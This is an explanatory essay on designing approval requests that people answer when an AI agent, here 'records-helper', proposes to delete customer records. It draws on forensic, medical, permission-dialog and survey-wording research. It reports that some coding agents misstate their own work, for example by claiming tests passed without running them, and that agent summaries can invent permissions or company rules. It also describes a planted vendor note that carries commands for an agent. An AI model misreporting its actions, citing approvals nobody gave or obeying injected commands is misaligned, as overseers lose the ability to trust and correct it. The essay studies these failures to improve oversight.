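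The study tested only five examiners, and the story they heard was extreme. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a later study in which examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Some of those judgments would have changed anyway. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners who saw the same prints again reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. Because the two figures come from different studies, they support only a rough guess that the confession or alibi caused about half of the changes in the later study, or slightly fewer.

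The problem extends beyond fingerprints. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one already believes, in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes this bias as a change in the examiner's threshold. After seeing photographs of mutilated murder victims, an examiner may unconsciously accept a weaker resemblance as a match. In the terms used for approvals, this is a shift in c with no change in d′. Some laboratories therefore withhold everything the examiner doesn't need for the comparison. Critics reply that context makes decisions more accurate, but in a mathematical model by Bill Thompson, a lower threshold caused by irrelevant information can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person.

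A confession is good evidence that a suspect is guilty, but there is reason to hide it from a fingerprint examiner, who only has to decide whether two prints came from the same finger. The court will hear about the confession separately, and if it has already influenced the examiner's finding, the court will count the confession twice.

Unlike a forensic examiner's, Maria's answer is usually final. Nobody will later combine it with the instruction and the log, so she needs to weigh them herself. Hiding background from her, as a laboratory hides it from an examiner, would bring back the invoice problem. The narrower lesson from forensics is that some facts will push her towards an answer even though they are equally true of good and bad requests.

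For any piece of background, a developer can ask whether it would appear more often with acceptable requests than with unacceptable ones. The answers below, for the request to send `report.csv`, are judgments rather than research findings.

| Background | Does it help tell a good request from a bad one? | Likely effect on the approver |
|---|---|---|
| The user allowed summary totals only, and the file contains raw rows | yes | refuses |
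| A vendor's note contained commands for the agent | yes, it makes a bad request more likely | looks more closely |
| The agent checked the auditor's address twice | no, the address is right either way | feels reassured |
| The auditor is waiting and has asked twice today | no | approves faster |

The auditor's impatience, in the last row, affects how much a wrong refusal would matter, but it is no evidence about what is in the file. A wrong refusal hardly matters if the auditor can wait until tomorrow, but it could be expensive if it causes a missed filing deadline. A fact like this can reasonably change how ready Maria is to approve. It belongs near the information about what happens if she refuses, where she is less likely to mistake it for evidence that the file is safe.

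The second row also requires judgment, because agents routinely read documents written by strangers. If half of those documents contain something that resembles a command, a warning about it will soon mean little to the person approving the action.

### Handing over a patient

When a hospital shift ends, the departing doctor or nurse has to give the next one the background on each patient, and a forgotten detail can be dangerous. Many hospitals therefore use a fixed list of topics. One such list, SBAR, stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. Another, I-PASS, covers illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, situational awareness (what might go wrong and what to do about it), and a synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

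*Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* reports that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients fell by 30% after nine training programs for doctors in the United States and Canada introduced I-PASS. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* gives the starting rate in a large study of such handoffs as 24 errors per 100 admissions. A 23% reduction from that rate would leave about 18 or 19 errors per 100 admissions.

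The improvement can't be credited to the list of topics alone, because the programs introduced the list together with staff training and other changes. A software company that copied the five headings into an approval request would be adopting only the easiest part of those programs.

Better handovers also don't always lead to better results for patients. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 written handovers. Eight of the nine kinds of content it tracked had improved 18 months after the intervention, but there was no significant difference in outcomes such as readmission to hospital. Serious complications are rare, so the study could have missed a real benefit. *The use of Introduction, Situation, Background, Assessment, and Recommendation handover* (Lazzari and Rabottini,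 2025), a review of an extended version of SBAR, also describes its effect on outcomes as uncertain. Similarly, the number of fields developers fill in on an approval request doesn't show whether approvers are making better decisions.

A new format doesn't always change what people tell each other. *Evaluation of a Novel Handoff Communication Strategy* compared emergency doctors' telephone handovers before and after the hospital introduced an extended form of SBAR, with 110 calls in each group. Doctors mentioned the patient's history in 86 calls before and 82 after. They mentioned the severity of the illness in 8 calls before and 16 after, a difference that could be due to chance. The average call became 13 seconds longer.

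An agent's application can copy Maria's instruction from the chat and the agent's calls from its own records every time, whereas a tired doctor might forget a field. Choosing which steps to show is harder. Records-helper may have made 40 calls before it asks to delete `temp_0412.csv`, and Maria needs to see the one that saved her 240 customers to that file.

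## The reason the agent gives for its request

In the full version of its request, records-helper justifies the deletion to Maria by saying that inactive customers distort the sales report. The application can get the number of rows from the database, but this reason comes from the agent. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any next step, and the deletion goes ahead only if Maria approves it.

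A single reason often contains several claims. Suppose records-helper writes: "You asked me to clear out customers we no longer need. These 240 are inactive and distort the sales report. I have saved a copy."

| Claim | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Maria asked for this | her own message |
| The customers are inactive | the tables of orders and refund claims |
| They distort the sales report | somebody who knows how the firm calculates the report |
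| The agent saved a copy | the log of the agent's tool calls |

Three of the four claims can be checked against records that the agent didn't write, and the application could show Maria those records. In this case the log would contradict the last claim, because records-helper saved nothing. Logs can be incomplete too, but the software that keeps them adds an entry whenever the agent makes a call, and the entry isn't meant to justify the call.

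A reason helps Maria most when the agent has misunderstood her. If records-helper explains that it is deleting customer records to free up storage, she can see that it is working on the wrong problem. A reason helps much less when the agent has overlooked something. If records-helper never checked for refund claims, it will give the same reason whether or not there are any, so the reason can persuade her to approve the deletion without helping her find out whether claims exist.

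### Explanations in phone permission requests

When an iPhone app asks to use contacts, photos or location, its developer can add a line of explanation to the dialog. *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior* (Tan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) tested whether these explanations change people's answers. According to Xu's lecture slides of the same title, 568 participants approved 74% of the requests that had an explanation and 66% of those without one.

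The researchers also wrote 14 explanations for an invented app called Party Planner. Participants rated some explanations higher than others, but approval rates did not differ significantly between them. People approved more often when there was an explanation than when there was none. Together, these results look like a change in readiness to approve, but the slides don't separate out the requests that people should have refused, so d′ can't be calculated from them.

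Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Beats Context*, studied the explanation and timing of permission requests. They built working imitations of 30 Android apps, and each of 473 participants tried four of them. The apps asked for access either as soon as they opened or when they needed the data, with or without an explanation. Each explanation named the data and how the app would use it, such as to find nearby bus stops.

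An explanation multiplied the odds that people would grant access by 2.73, and asking at the moment of need multiplied them by 1.48. The predicted approval rate was 74% with neither and 92% with both.

| | Asked when the app opened | Asked when the app needed the data |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74% | 81% |
| Explanation | 89% | 92% |

Explanations also made people feel better informed. The increase on a seven-point scale was 0.66 points when the app asked on opening, but only about 0.29 when it asked as it needed the data, presumably because people could already see what the data was for. An agent usually asks in the middle of a task, so an explanation would probably help Maria less, if she has been following the work, than her colleague in Slack, who gets the request without the conversation.

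People can feel informed without being informed. Elbitar and colleagues used only explanations that gave real information, so they could not tell whether empty or false ones would have made people feel just as well informed. When they asked people what an explanation had contained, 49% of the answers were at least partly right and 45% were unrelated to the explanation.

The app's developer writes these explanations, but 37% of participants thought theirs came from the phone's operating system. To prevent this, Elbitar and colleagues suggest printing the app's name and the word "says" before the developer's text. Similarly, if the application displays an agent's reason in a neat box, Maria may think the application has checked it.

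### A larger experiment that found no effect

Berke and Johnson (2026), in *Approximate vs Precise*, tested different explanations for location requests with 2,579 Android users in the United States. The requests came from a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-sharing app. Some included no reason. Others included a fuller reason, a reason that mentioned advertising, or the uninformative reason "Your location is needed for app functionality."

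Berke and Johnson found no significant effect of any of these reasons on whether people allowed access, or on whether they shared a precise or an approximate location. Only 32% could identify the last reason they had seen. Even among those 829 people, the reasons had no significant effect.

The type of app made a large difference. Participants refused location access to the wallpaper app 42.9% of the time, the news app 16.9% and the ride-sharing app 2.4%. If allowing the wallpaper app counts as a wrong approval and allowing the ride-sharing app as a right one, d′ is about 1.80. Participants could distinguish the apps this well because they knew what each was for. Still, more than half gave the wallpaper app their location, which it didn't need.

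The wallpaper app's fuller reason was to "improve our service" and provide a better experience, which didn't explain why a wallpaper app needed the user's location. The experiment therefore shows that a poor reason didn't make people less willing to share their location, but it is a weaker test of whether a good explanation could have helped them.

Unlike the earlier studies, Berke and Johnson may have found no effect because they compared a group that never saw a reason with groups that always did. Participants in the earlier studies saw some requests with explanations and some without, which may have drawn their attention to the difference. Another possible explanation is that Berke and Johnson used familiar types of apps whose need for location was easy to guess. Elbitar and colleagues found that explanations made the most difference to how informed people felt when the situation itself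 gave them little information.

Smith and Jain (2027), in *When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason*, report an experiment with the same design and number of participants, so it is probably the same data and not a second confirmation. They add that reasons could improve people's opinion of Android as long as the reasons didn't mention advertising. They also surveyed 323 app developers. Most supported making reasons compulsory, but many worried that some apps would give dishonest ones.

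More specific wording may still get more approvals. CISPA, the German research institute where Elbitar works, describes a later study of hers in which people who understood why an app needed access felt better informed and more in control, and both feelings made them more likely to approve. More approvals are useful to an app developer, but they help the person approving an agent's actions only if specific wording increases approval of good requests more than bad ones.

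### An empty reason at the photocopier

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known experiment on reasons that contain no information. Someone approached people who were about to use a library photocopier and asked to go first, giving no reason, a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The researchers counted the favor as small if the person asking had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, and as large otherwise.

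| Reason given | Agreed to a small favor | Agreed to a large favor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

With the large favor, the empty reason did no better than no reason. Popular accounts usually describe only the small favor and present the word "because" as enough to get a yes. The groups were small, with about 15 people each for the small favor and 25 for the large one, so the exact percentages aren't reliable.

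Folkes (1985) partly repeated the experiment and found that people did pay attention to the reason. They were less willing to help someone who simply didn't want to wait than someone whose reason was beyond their control. Berke and Johnson's uninformative explanation, which was similar to "because I have to make copies", had no detectable effect in a far larger sample. An empty reason may sometimes help to get a yes, but a firm shouldn't assume that it always will.

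Deleting 240 customers is a large request, but its size may not protect Maria. At the photocopier, the person who agreed to a large favor had to stand and wait, while Maria only has to click once and other people bear most of the consequences. She may respond to the request as a small favor unless it makes the size of the deletion obvious.

### When an explanation makes checking worthwhile

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explaining an AI's advice made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Researchers call accepting wrong advice overreliance. The participants classified reviews or answered reasoning questions with the AI's help, and they did no better with explanations than when they saw only how confident the AI was. Early research had often assumed that people would use explanations to catch a system's mistakes.

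Work on language models has found something similar. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. People were better at judging which answers to believe when the wording of the explanations reflected the model's confidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when they also got sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

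*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain from checking. In its experiments, people solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. If an explanation takes as much work to check as the original problem takes to solve, it gives people no added reason to check the answer.

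The idea can be written as a rule for when checking an agent's request is worth an approver's time:

k < p × q × L

Here k is the time a check takes, p is the chance the request is bad, q is the chance a check would catch a bad request, and L is the time the approver would lose by wrongly approving one. Suppose Maria thinks 1 deletion in 100 is bad, a check would catch 80% of the bad ones, and she would lose four hours if she approved a bad one. A check then saves her 0.01 × 0.8 × 240 minutes on average, or about 1.9 minutes.

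If she has to spend ten minutes asking the data team about refund claims, she is better off trusting records-helper. Checking is worthwhile if the request links to the 240 customers, with any open claims at the top, because it then takes her only 20 seconds.

If the agent gives a persuasive reason but no link, the check still takes ten minutes. The reason may also convince her that only 1 deletion in 500 is bad. Checking would then be worth only 23 seconds of her time, so even the 20-second check would hardly seem justified.

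The numbers are invented, and nobody does this calculation before clicking a button, but it shows how an explanation can increase or decrease checking, depending on whether it changes the effort a check takes or only Maria's opinion of the agent. It also shows a problem that a better explanation can't solve. L counts only Maria's own loss from a mistake, so she may sensibly skip a check that the three customers waiting for refunds would want her to make.

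*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this account. The researchers gave 303 people tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with help from an agent that the researchers had secretly manipulated. Some participants saw a single notice about risks at the start, some saw a reminder beside every reply, and some got an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious.

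| Warning | People who noticed anything unusual |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside each reply | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupted the task | 25.0% |

These figures include people who were unsure whether they had noticed something. With the single notice, only 2.7% could identify what had gone wrong.

The interrupting alert helped most where people could easily check the agent's work. The share who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% to 50% on a web search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% on a task of choosing transport for a trip, which required comparing details. People who are interrupted still need an easy way to find the problem.

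The comparison is less certain than it looks because Li and colleagues report two different sets of group sizes. The groups are nearly equal in one set, while in the other 183 people saw the single notice and 60 saw each of the others. Every task also contained an attack, so the study couldn't measure how often the warnings would have made people suspicious of an honest agent.

### How closely agents' accounts match their actions

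Whether Maria should rely on an agent's reason also depends on how accurate such accounts usually are. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares what coding agents wrote about their work with logs of what the agents actually did in 5,851 sessions with developers working on their own projects.

On average, the agent's final report referred to 9.4% of its actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But a reader can't recover the rest from the report. A language model asked to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. The reports were about equally incomplete whether or not the agent had kept to its plan.

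The kind of error did depend on the plan. When an agent did what it had planned, its report followed the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more the sequence of actions in its report resembled the plan rather than the log (correlation 0.55). This measure is coarse because it compares only types of action, such as reading and writing, and it doesn't show that any particular sentence was false.

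Records-helper plans to count the rows, save a copy and delete the originals. The danger for Maria is that the copy fails, the agent carries on, and its account to her still describes the steps it had planned.

Some agents in the logs also made plainly unsupported claims. One reported "All tests pass" after searching through test files without running any tests. Another reported that it had created a pull request (a formal proposal to change a project's code), but its log showed that it had only inspected an automated run of the project's checks and read some files.

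The frequency of unsupported claims is unknown. The researchers used a language model to check claims against the logs, and it labeled 35.3% of them unsupported. They decided not to rely on this figure after checking 99 of the model's verdicts by hand. The model agreed with the human reader only 56% of the time, and its errors usually favored the agent.

That failure matters to any firm that wants a second model to check an agent's reasons before Maria sees them. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human reader judged unsupported, and 29 of the 36 that the reader judged supported. If these verdicts were approvals, d′ would be about 0.64, which is poor. The sample deliberately covered different kinds of verdict and left out claims that simple matching rules could settle, so a checker might do better on everyday claims. Even so, labeling a reason "checked by AI" would overstate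 how reliable this checker is.

### Permissions that nobody gave

An agent can claim in its reason that somebody has already agreed, such as "The data team approved this yesterday." This is particularly persuasive because it suggests that Maria's own approval is a formality.

In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied how false claims of this kind arise without an attacker. When a task runs too long for a model to keep the whole history, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. Chu gave agents invented tasks with a complete record of who had permitted what, then looked for summaries that misstated those permissions.

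In one case, Ben Mehta approved a renaming, then withdrew his approval two steps later. The summary contained the false claim that he had approved it on one condition. Chu restarted the agent from this summary four times, and it carried out the renaming twice. It never carried out the renaming when neutral text replaced the false claim.

| Model | Summaries with a permission nobody gave | Summaries with a restriction nobody set |
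|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 1,044 (0.1%) | 13 of 1,044 (1.2%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14 of 1,094 (1.3%) | 26 of 1,094 (2.4%) |

The true rates may be higher, because the two AI readers that confirmed the errors read only summaries that a simpler program had flagged. Both models are small, and larger ones may do better or worse. The agent wrote the summaries as notes to itself, so Chu didn't test whether people would believe them.

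An approval request could still repeat the mistake. If records-helper has lost the original conversation and its notes list an approval that was later withdrawn, it may cite that approval to Maria, with nothing in its memory to show the withdrawal. She can't detect the error by asking the agent whether it is sure. The application would have to look up the approval in a record kept outside the agent's notes and show her who gave it, what it covered, and whether it still stands.

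An agent may also ask for approval it doesn't need because it believes in a rule that doesn't exist. Some of the agents in the study made up requirements like "Company policy requires your approval," which sound like facts about the firm. A vague instruction, "Some actions need approval," seems to have been partly responsible. When Chu replaced it with one explaining where requirements come from, invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks, and the agents still asked for the approvals they did need about as often.

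### Three ways to present the reason

Records-helper's request could omit the reason, include it as ordinary text, or present it as the agent's claim, next to what the firm's systems have recorded.

| | No reason | Agent's reason | Marked reason with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Allow records-helper to delete 240 customer records? | Allow records-helper to delete 240 customer records? | Allow records-helper to delete 240 customer records? |
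| Reason | | These customers are inactive. I have saved a copy. | Written by records-helper, not checked: "These customers are inactive. I have saved a copy." |
| Records | | | Open refund claims: 3. Copies saved during this task: none. |

The version without a reason is quick to read and can't mislead Maria about the customers or the copy. But if records-helper has misunderstood her and is trying to free up storage, she loses an easy chance to find out. She also has to guess the reason, and because she expects a cleanup, she will probably assume it's a good one.

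The second version makes this request worse, though it would reveal the problem if the agent had misunderstood its task. Both sentences would be true if the deletion were harmless. Here one is false and the other is doubtful, but Maria can't see that. If people react to the reason as they did to the explanations in the earlier phone studies, she will be more willing to approve and will feel better informed. Adding "I recommend approving" would turn the reason into a recommended answer and might make her even more likely to approve.

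With the third version, Maria can see both problems in a few seconds because the records bear directly on the agent's claims. The ledger tested by Hossain and colleagues similarly put the relevant earlier steps beside the proposed action. A true but unrelated figure, such as "Open refund claims: 3" beside a reason about storage space, would be a poor match. It might even make the reason seem more credible, just as green ticks seem to have reassured people who were checking an agent's answers.

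The application can handle some contradictions without Maria. It can compare "I have saved a copy" with the log and, as with a wrong row count, hold back the request until the agent corrects it. The refund claims need her judgment, because whether a customer with an open claim is "inactive" depends on what she meant. If the application has no record to show, it should state that plainly.

The words "not checked" may do little on their own. Elbitar and colleagues proposed labeling the source of an explanation but didn't test the label, and most of Berke and Johnson's participants couldn't identify the reason itself a few moments later. If the third version works, it may be entirely because of the records, so a fair test would include a fourth version with the records and no reason. If approvers did equally well with the fourth version, the firm could leave the agent's reason out of the request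 and let Maria open it when she wanted to know what the agent was trying to do.

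## The wording of the question

Besides its fields, an approval request contains a question for Maria. So far the question has mostly been "Allow records-helper to delete 240 customer records?" The agent could propose exactly the same deletion by asking "May I clean up these old records?" or "Is there any reason not to delete these records?"

Survey researchers have studied rewordings like these for more than 80 years. Opinion questions seldom have a correct answer, so most of the research shows only whether a wording moves people towards yes or no. For approvals, such a shift would be a change in c. Surveys tell us less about whether a wording also helps people tell good requests from bad ones.

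### Forbidding and not allowing

Donald Rugg published the best-known experiment in 1941. He asked one group of Americans, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" He asked another group the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports that 62% of the first group said the country should not allow the speeches, but only 46% of the second said it should forbid them, even though refusing to allow the speeches amounts to forbidding them.

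*Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* gives the same results as 75% and 54%, probably because these figures leave out people who had no opinion.

| | Asked about allowing | Asked about forbidding |
|---|---|---|
| Against the speeches | 75% (answered no) | 54% (answered yes) |
| For the speeches | 25% (answered yes) | 46% (answered no) |

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, among others, repeated the comparison and found the asymmetry again, but it did not appear every time. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013) explain in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* that its size and even its direction varied between questions and studies. Holleman (1999), in *Wording Effects in Survey Research*, pooled the experiments conducted since 1940 and found a "quite large" average effect, with huge variation around it. A new experiment would therefore probably find the asymmetry, but nobody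 could predict its strength, and a few experiments would find the reverse.

Klein and colleagues repeated Rugg's experiment in 36 samples, 25 of them from the United States, with 6,292 people answering this question. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations and is not the d′ used for approvals. They first published a figure of 1.96, but in 2019 they corrected a coding error and reduced it to 0.76, compared with 0.46 in Rugg's data. The asymmetry was statistically significant in 81% of the samples, and no sample showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

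Even the corrected figure may be too high. The correction also reports a chi-squared statistic (χ²) of 328.83, and a standard formula converts this into Cohen's d:

d = 2 × √(χ² ÷ (N − χ²)) = 2 × √(328.83 ÷ 5,963) ≈ 0.47

The same formula reproduces the published effects for three other experiments in the table that had two possible answers. If it applies here too, the modern effect is almost exactly the size of Rugg's, though the asymmetry is real whichever figure is correct.

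### Why people reject both words

Rugg, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, thought that "forbid" made the "implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". That may be true of political speech, but it can't explain why the asymmetry also appears with other subjects.

The leading explanation comes from *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (Hippler and Schwarz, 1986), which reports four experiments with 1,008 German adults. It proposes that people who don't much care about an issue are unwilling to say yes to either allowing or forbidding it. A person has to be somewhat in favor of something to say it should be allowed, and definitely against it to say it should be forbidden. People in between answer no to both questions, so they count as opponents when asked about allowing it and as supporters when asked about forbidding it.

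In Rugg's figures, 25% said yes to allowing the speeches and 54% said yes to forbidding them, so about 21% would have said no to both. This is only an estimate because different people answered the two questions.

Holleman (2006), in *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'*, tested the explanation in ten experiments and concluded that it accounts for only part of the asymmetry. Answers to "allow" questions also have vaguer meanings than answers to "forbid" questions, so they measure people's opinions less consistently. This is a minor problem for software because approval requests often use "allow". A button has a fixed effect, which removes some of the vagueness, but Maria may still not know whether "Allow" covers one deletion or every later deletion in the task.

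A survey researcher only counts a "no", but an agent acts on it, so the same answer can have opposite results depending on how the question is worded. Suppose Maria has no firm view about the 240 records and says no to whichever question she is asked. If the question is "Allow records-helper to delete these records?", the records stay. If it is "Should I be stopped from deleting these records?", the agent deletes them.

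Rugg's 75% and 54% are 0.57 standard deviations apart on the bell curve used to calculate d′. As a hypothetical example, suppose that asking whether to stop the deletion lowers the threshold for approval by the same amount, starting from the rates used earlier for a bare request.

| Question | Approve acceptable | Approve unacceptable | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should I be allowed to delete them? | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
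| Should I be stopped from deleting them? | 97% | 80% | 1.03 | −1.34 |

The new wording produces a third more wrong approvals, and approvers are no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Rugg's subject was very different from database maintenance, so the real shift could be much smaller.

### Agreeing with whatever the statement says

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Researchers test for it by asking some people about a statement and others about its opposite. Falthzik and Jolson (1974), whose work Kamoen and colleagues describe, used pairs such as "Unit pricing is beneficial to a majority of consumers" and the same sentence with "not" added. For 7 of 12 statements, people were more likely to agree with the positive version than to disagree with the negative one, which suggests that some of them would have agreed with either.

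Acquiescence works against the asymmetry Rugg found, where people tended to say no to both versions. Kamoen and colleagues investigated which tendency is more general. In twelve experiments, Dutch participants read a text and then rated it. Some rated how much they agreed that it was, for example, "personal", some rated how much they agreed that it was "impersonal", and others placed it on a scale between the two words.

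The researchers tested 13 pairs of words this way. For five pairs, people were more willing to reject the negative word than to accept the positive one, the opposite of what acquiescence would produce, and the effect held up across the experiments. For "personal" and "impersonal", the gap was 0.59 points on a scale of about seven. The other eight pairs had no reliable overall effect.

A designer therefore can't assume that people will say yes to whatever an agent asks. But if Maria does tend to agree, "These 240 records are no longer needed, correct?" will get her approval to delete them more easily than "Are any of these 240 records still needed?", because answering yes to the second question means keeping the records.

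Survey researchers can mix positive and negative statements so that a habit of agreeing roughly cancels out over the questionnaire. This doesn't work for approvals, because each answer has its own consequence. If Maria wrongly agrees to delete one set of records and wrongly agrees to keep another, her answers look balanced on average, but the firm has still lost the deleted records.

### What the verb takes for granted

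A question can also assume something the other person hasn't been asked to accept. Linguists call this a presupposition. For example, "When did you stop overcharging customers?" presupposes that the overcharging happened. A loaded verb can have a similar effect without strictly presupposing anything.

Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer studied how the verb in a question affects the answer in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974). They showed students films of car crashes, then asked some how fast the cars had been going when they "hit" each other and others how fast they had been going when they "smashed into" each other. The average estimate was 34.0 miles per hour with "hit" and 40.8 with "smashed".

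People might have given a higher number only because the verb suggested one. So in another experiment, Loftus and Palmer brought 150 students back a week later and asked whether they had seen any broken glass, although the film had shown none.

| Question a week earlier | Reported broken glass |
|---|---|
| How fast when the cars smashed into each other? | 16 of 50 |
| How fast when the cars hit each other? | 7 of 50 |
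| No question about speed | 6 of 50 |

Changing one verb in the question altered what some people later reported seeing, although two thirds of the "smashed" group still answered correctly. The film showed no broken glass, so nobody can calculate d′ from the experiment.

"May I clean up these old records?" similarly suggests that the records are clutter. If Maria accepts the suggestion, she may not think to ask whether any customers are waiting for a refund. "Delete" doesn't imply that the records are no longer needed. An alarming verb can make a careful action sound reckless, as in "May I wipe out these customer records?" when the agent has saved a copy and checked every claim.

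The students had to rely on memory, but Maria can check the verb against the exact command and the number of open claims if the request includes them. The verb has more influence when the request contains little else, or when she approves from the headline on her phone.

### Naming one option or both

An agent could ask "Should I delete these records?" or the fairer-sounding "Should I delete or keep these records?", which names both options. In a 1982 review of earlier research, Nico Molenaar concluded that people choose an option more often when a question presents it alone than when it presents it with an alternative. If that holds for approval requests, adding "or keep" would make people less likely to approve the deletion.

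Other studies found no such effect. Menezes and Elbert (1979) compared one-sided and two-sided versions of twelve questions and found no significant differences in the answers. Kamoen and colleagues got the same answers whether people rated a text on a positive word alone or on a scale between two opposites. Schuman and Presser concluded that adding a word like "oppose" makes "little, if any, difference" when a question already clearly implies that people can say no.

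This last point probably explains why "delete or keep" would achieve little. Anybody who reads "Should I delete these records?" knows that the alternative is to keep them. It is more promising to offer an alternative that Maria would not have thought of, such as "Should I delete these records, or move them to an archive for thirty days?" This changes the choice itself, since she can now approve a cleanup without risking a permanent loss. It might reduce both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, but only if the agent can create the archive.

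Apart from any persuasive effect, "Delete or keep?" makes typed answers easier to interpret. If Maria answers in a chat, "keep" is hard to misread, while the meaning of "no" depends on the question. The software still has to translate each word into the right action, and labeling the buttons is a separate problem.

### Wording and the weighing of arguments

So far the wording has mostly moved a threshold, but more recent experiments suggest that it can also change how people treat the evidence. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments in which 655 people in Poland gave their opinion about forbidding or allowing something, read arguments about it, and gave their opinion again.

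In the largest experiment, 329 people read three arguments for genetically modified crops and three against. On a scale from −5 to 5, this is how far the average opinion moved towards the other side:

| Initial opinion | Question about forbidding | Question about allowing |
|---|---|---|
| In favor of the crops | 1.63 | 0.72 |
| Against the crops | 2.17 | 0.97 |

People considering a ban moved about twice as far and showed less preference for arguments that fitted their existing opinion. The researchers suggest that "forbid" makes people cautious, so they rely less on what they already think.

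Maria, too, usually begins with an opinion, because she asked for a cleanup and expects to approve one. Asking her whether to block the deletion might lead her to take an open refund claim more seriously. That would improve her discrimination, which would be a reason to use this wording despite the threshold account's argument against it.

But being easier to persuade is useful only if good arguments persuade a person more than bad ones. In another experiment, 151 people who liked barbecuing in public parks read arguments against it. Some of the arguments were strong, such as the litter it would cause, and others were weak, such as the possibility that vegetarians would feel excluded. Participants recognized that the weak arguments were weaker, but the strong ones did not detectably change opinions more under either wording. An experiment this small could have missed a modest difference,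 but the result does not support the idea that "forbid" helps people tell serious objections from trivial ones.

### When the person answering has something at stake

The wording effects measured in surveys may be much larger than the effect on Maria. Someone answering a stranger's question about political speeches may never have considered the subject, and nothing happens as a result of their answer. Maria, however, knows some of the customers and will have to explain the deletion if it goes wrong.

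The leading explanation of the forbid and allow asymmetry supports this objection. It attributes the effect to indifferent people, so the effect should shrink among people who care. Holleman's meta-analysis also suggests that the strength of people's opinions matters, because the size of the asymmetry depended partly on how complex the issue was.

The Polish experiments provide some more direct evidence. The researchers kept only people who already leaned one way, and in four of five comparisons these people's initial opinions were about the same whether the question mentioned forbidding or allowing. The exception was a group of supporters in the second experiment. However, the researchers used the answers to the reworded question itself to decide who had an opinion. Anyone pushed to a neutral answer by the wording would have been left out of the comparison, which could have hidden part of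 the effect.

Having the facts at hand doesn't always remove the effect of wording either. Kamoen's participants had just read the text they were rating, but the wording of the question changed their ratings for five pairs of words. They had little reason to care about the result, though, so this answers only part of the objection.

A stake in the outcome is also different from a firm view about the request. Maria may care a lot about her customers and still be unsure whether these 240 rows should go. Her colleague in Slack may be indifferent, with neither a view nor a stake. For these different reasons, both could end up in the middle group that says no to both "allow" and "stop".

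Wording is therefore likely to have the least effect on approvers who understand the action and already know the right answer, and the most on those who can't judge the request. Approvers who can't judge the request are also the most at risk of approving a bad action.

### One deletion, four questions

The table applies these mechanisms to records-helper. The predictions are inferences from surveys and laboratory experiments with people, not results from agents' approval requests.

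| Question | What may influence Maria | Likely result if she is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| "May I clean up these old records?" | The verb suggests that the records are clutter, and yes is the agreeable answer | approval |
| "Should I delete or keep these 240 customer records?" | The question names both options, which may make little difference | hard to predict |
| "Is there any reason not to delete these 240 customer records?" | She has to think of an objection to stop the deletion | approval |
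| "Allow records-helper to delete 240 customer records?" | Saying yes to "allow" takes some active support | refusal |

The mechanisms can also have opposite effects. A habit of agreeing would make Maria more likely to say yes to the last question, while the threshold for "allow" would make her less likely to. Only a test with approvers could show which effect is stronger.

"Is there any reason not to…?" is the riskiest of the four. An honest "no" can mean that Maria has checked and found no reason, or that she hasn't checked. Records-helper would delete the rows in either case. A question like this could be useful earlier in the task, when the agent is collecting objections and doesn't need a quick answer. It could ask "Which of these customers might we still need?" and then request approval separately.

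A model that writes its own questions may also use softer words for some actions than for others. Suppose the agent asks whether to "allow" acceptable actions but uses a softer wording when it is overreaching, perhaps because it has misclassified a deletion as tidying up. If the softer wording raises approval of unacceptable requests from the invented 60% to 80%, d′ falls from 1.03 to about 0.44. The same wording would only have shifted c if the agent had used it for every request, but using it selectively makes bad requests harder to recognize.

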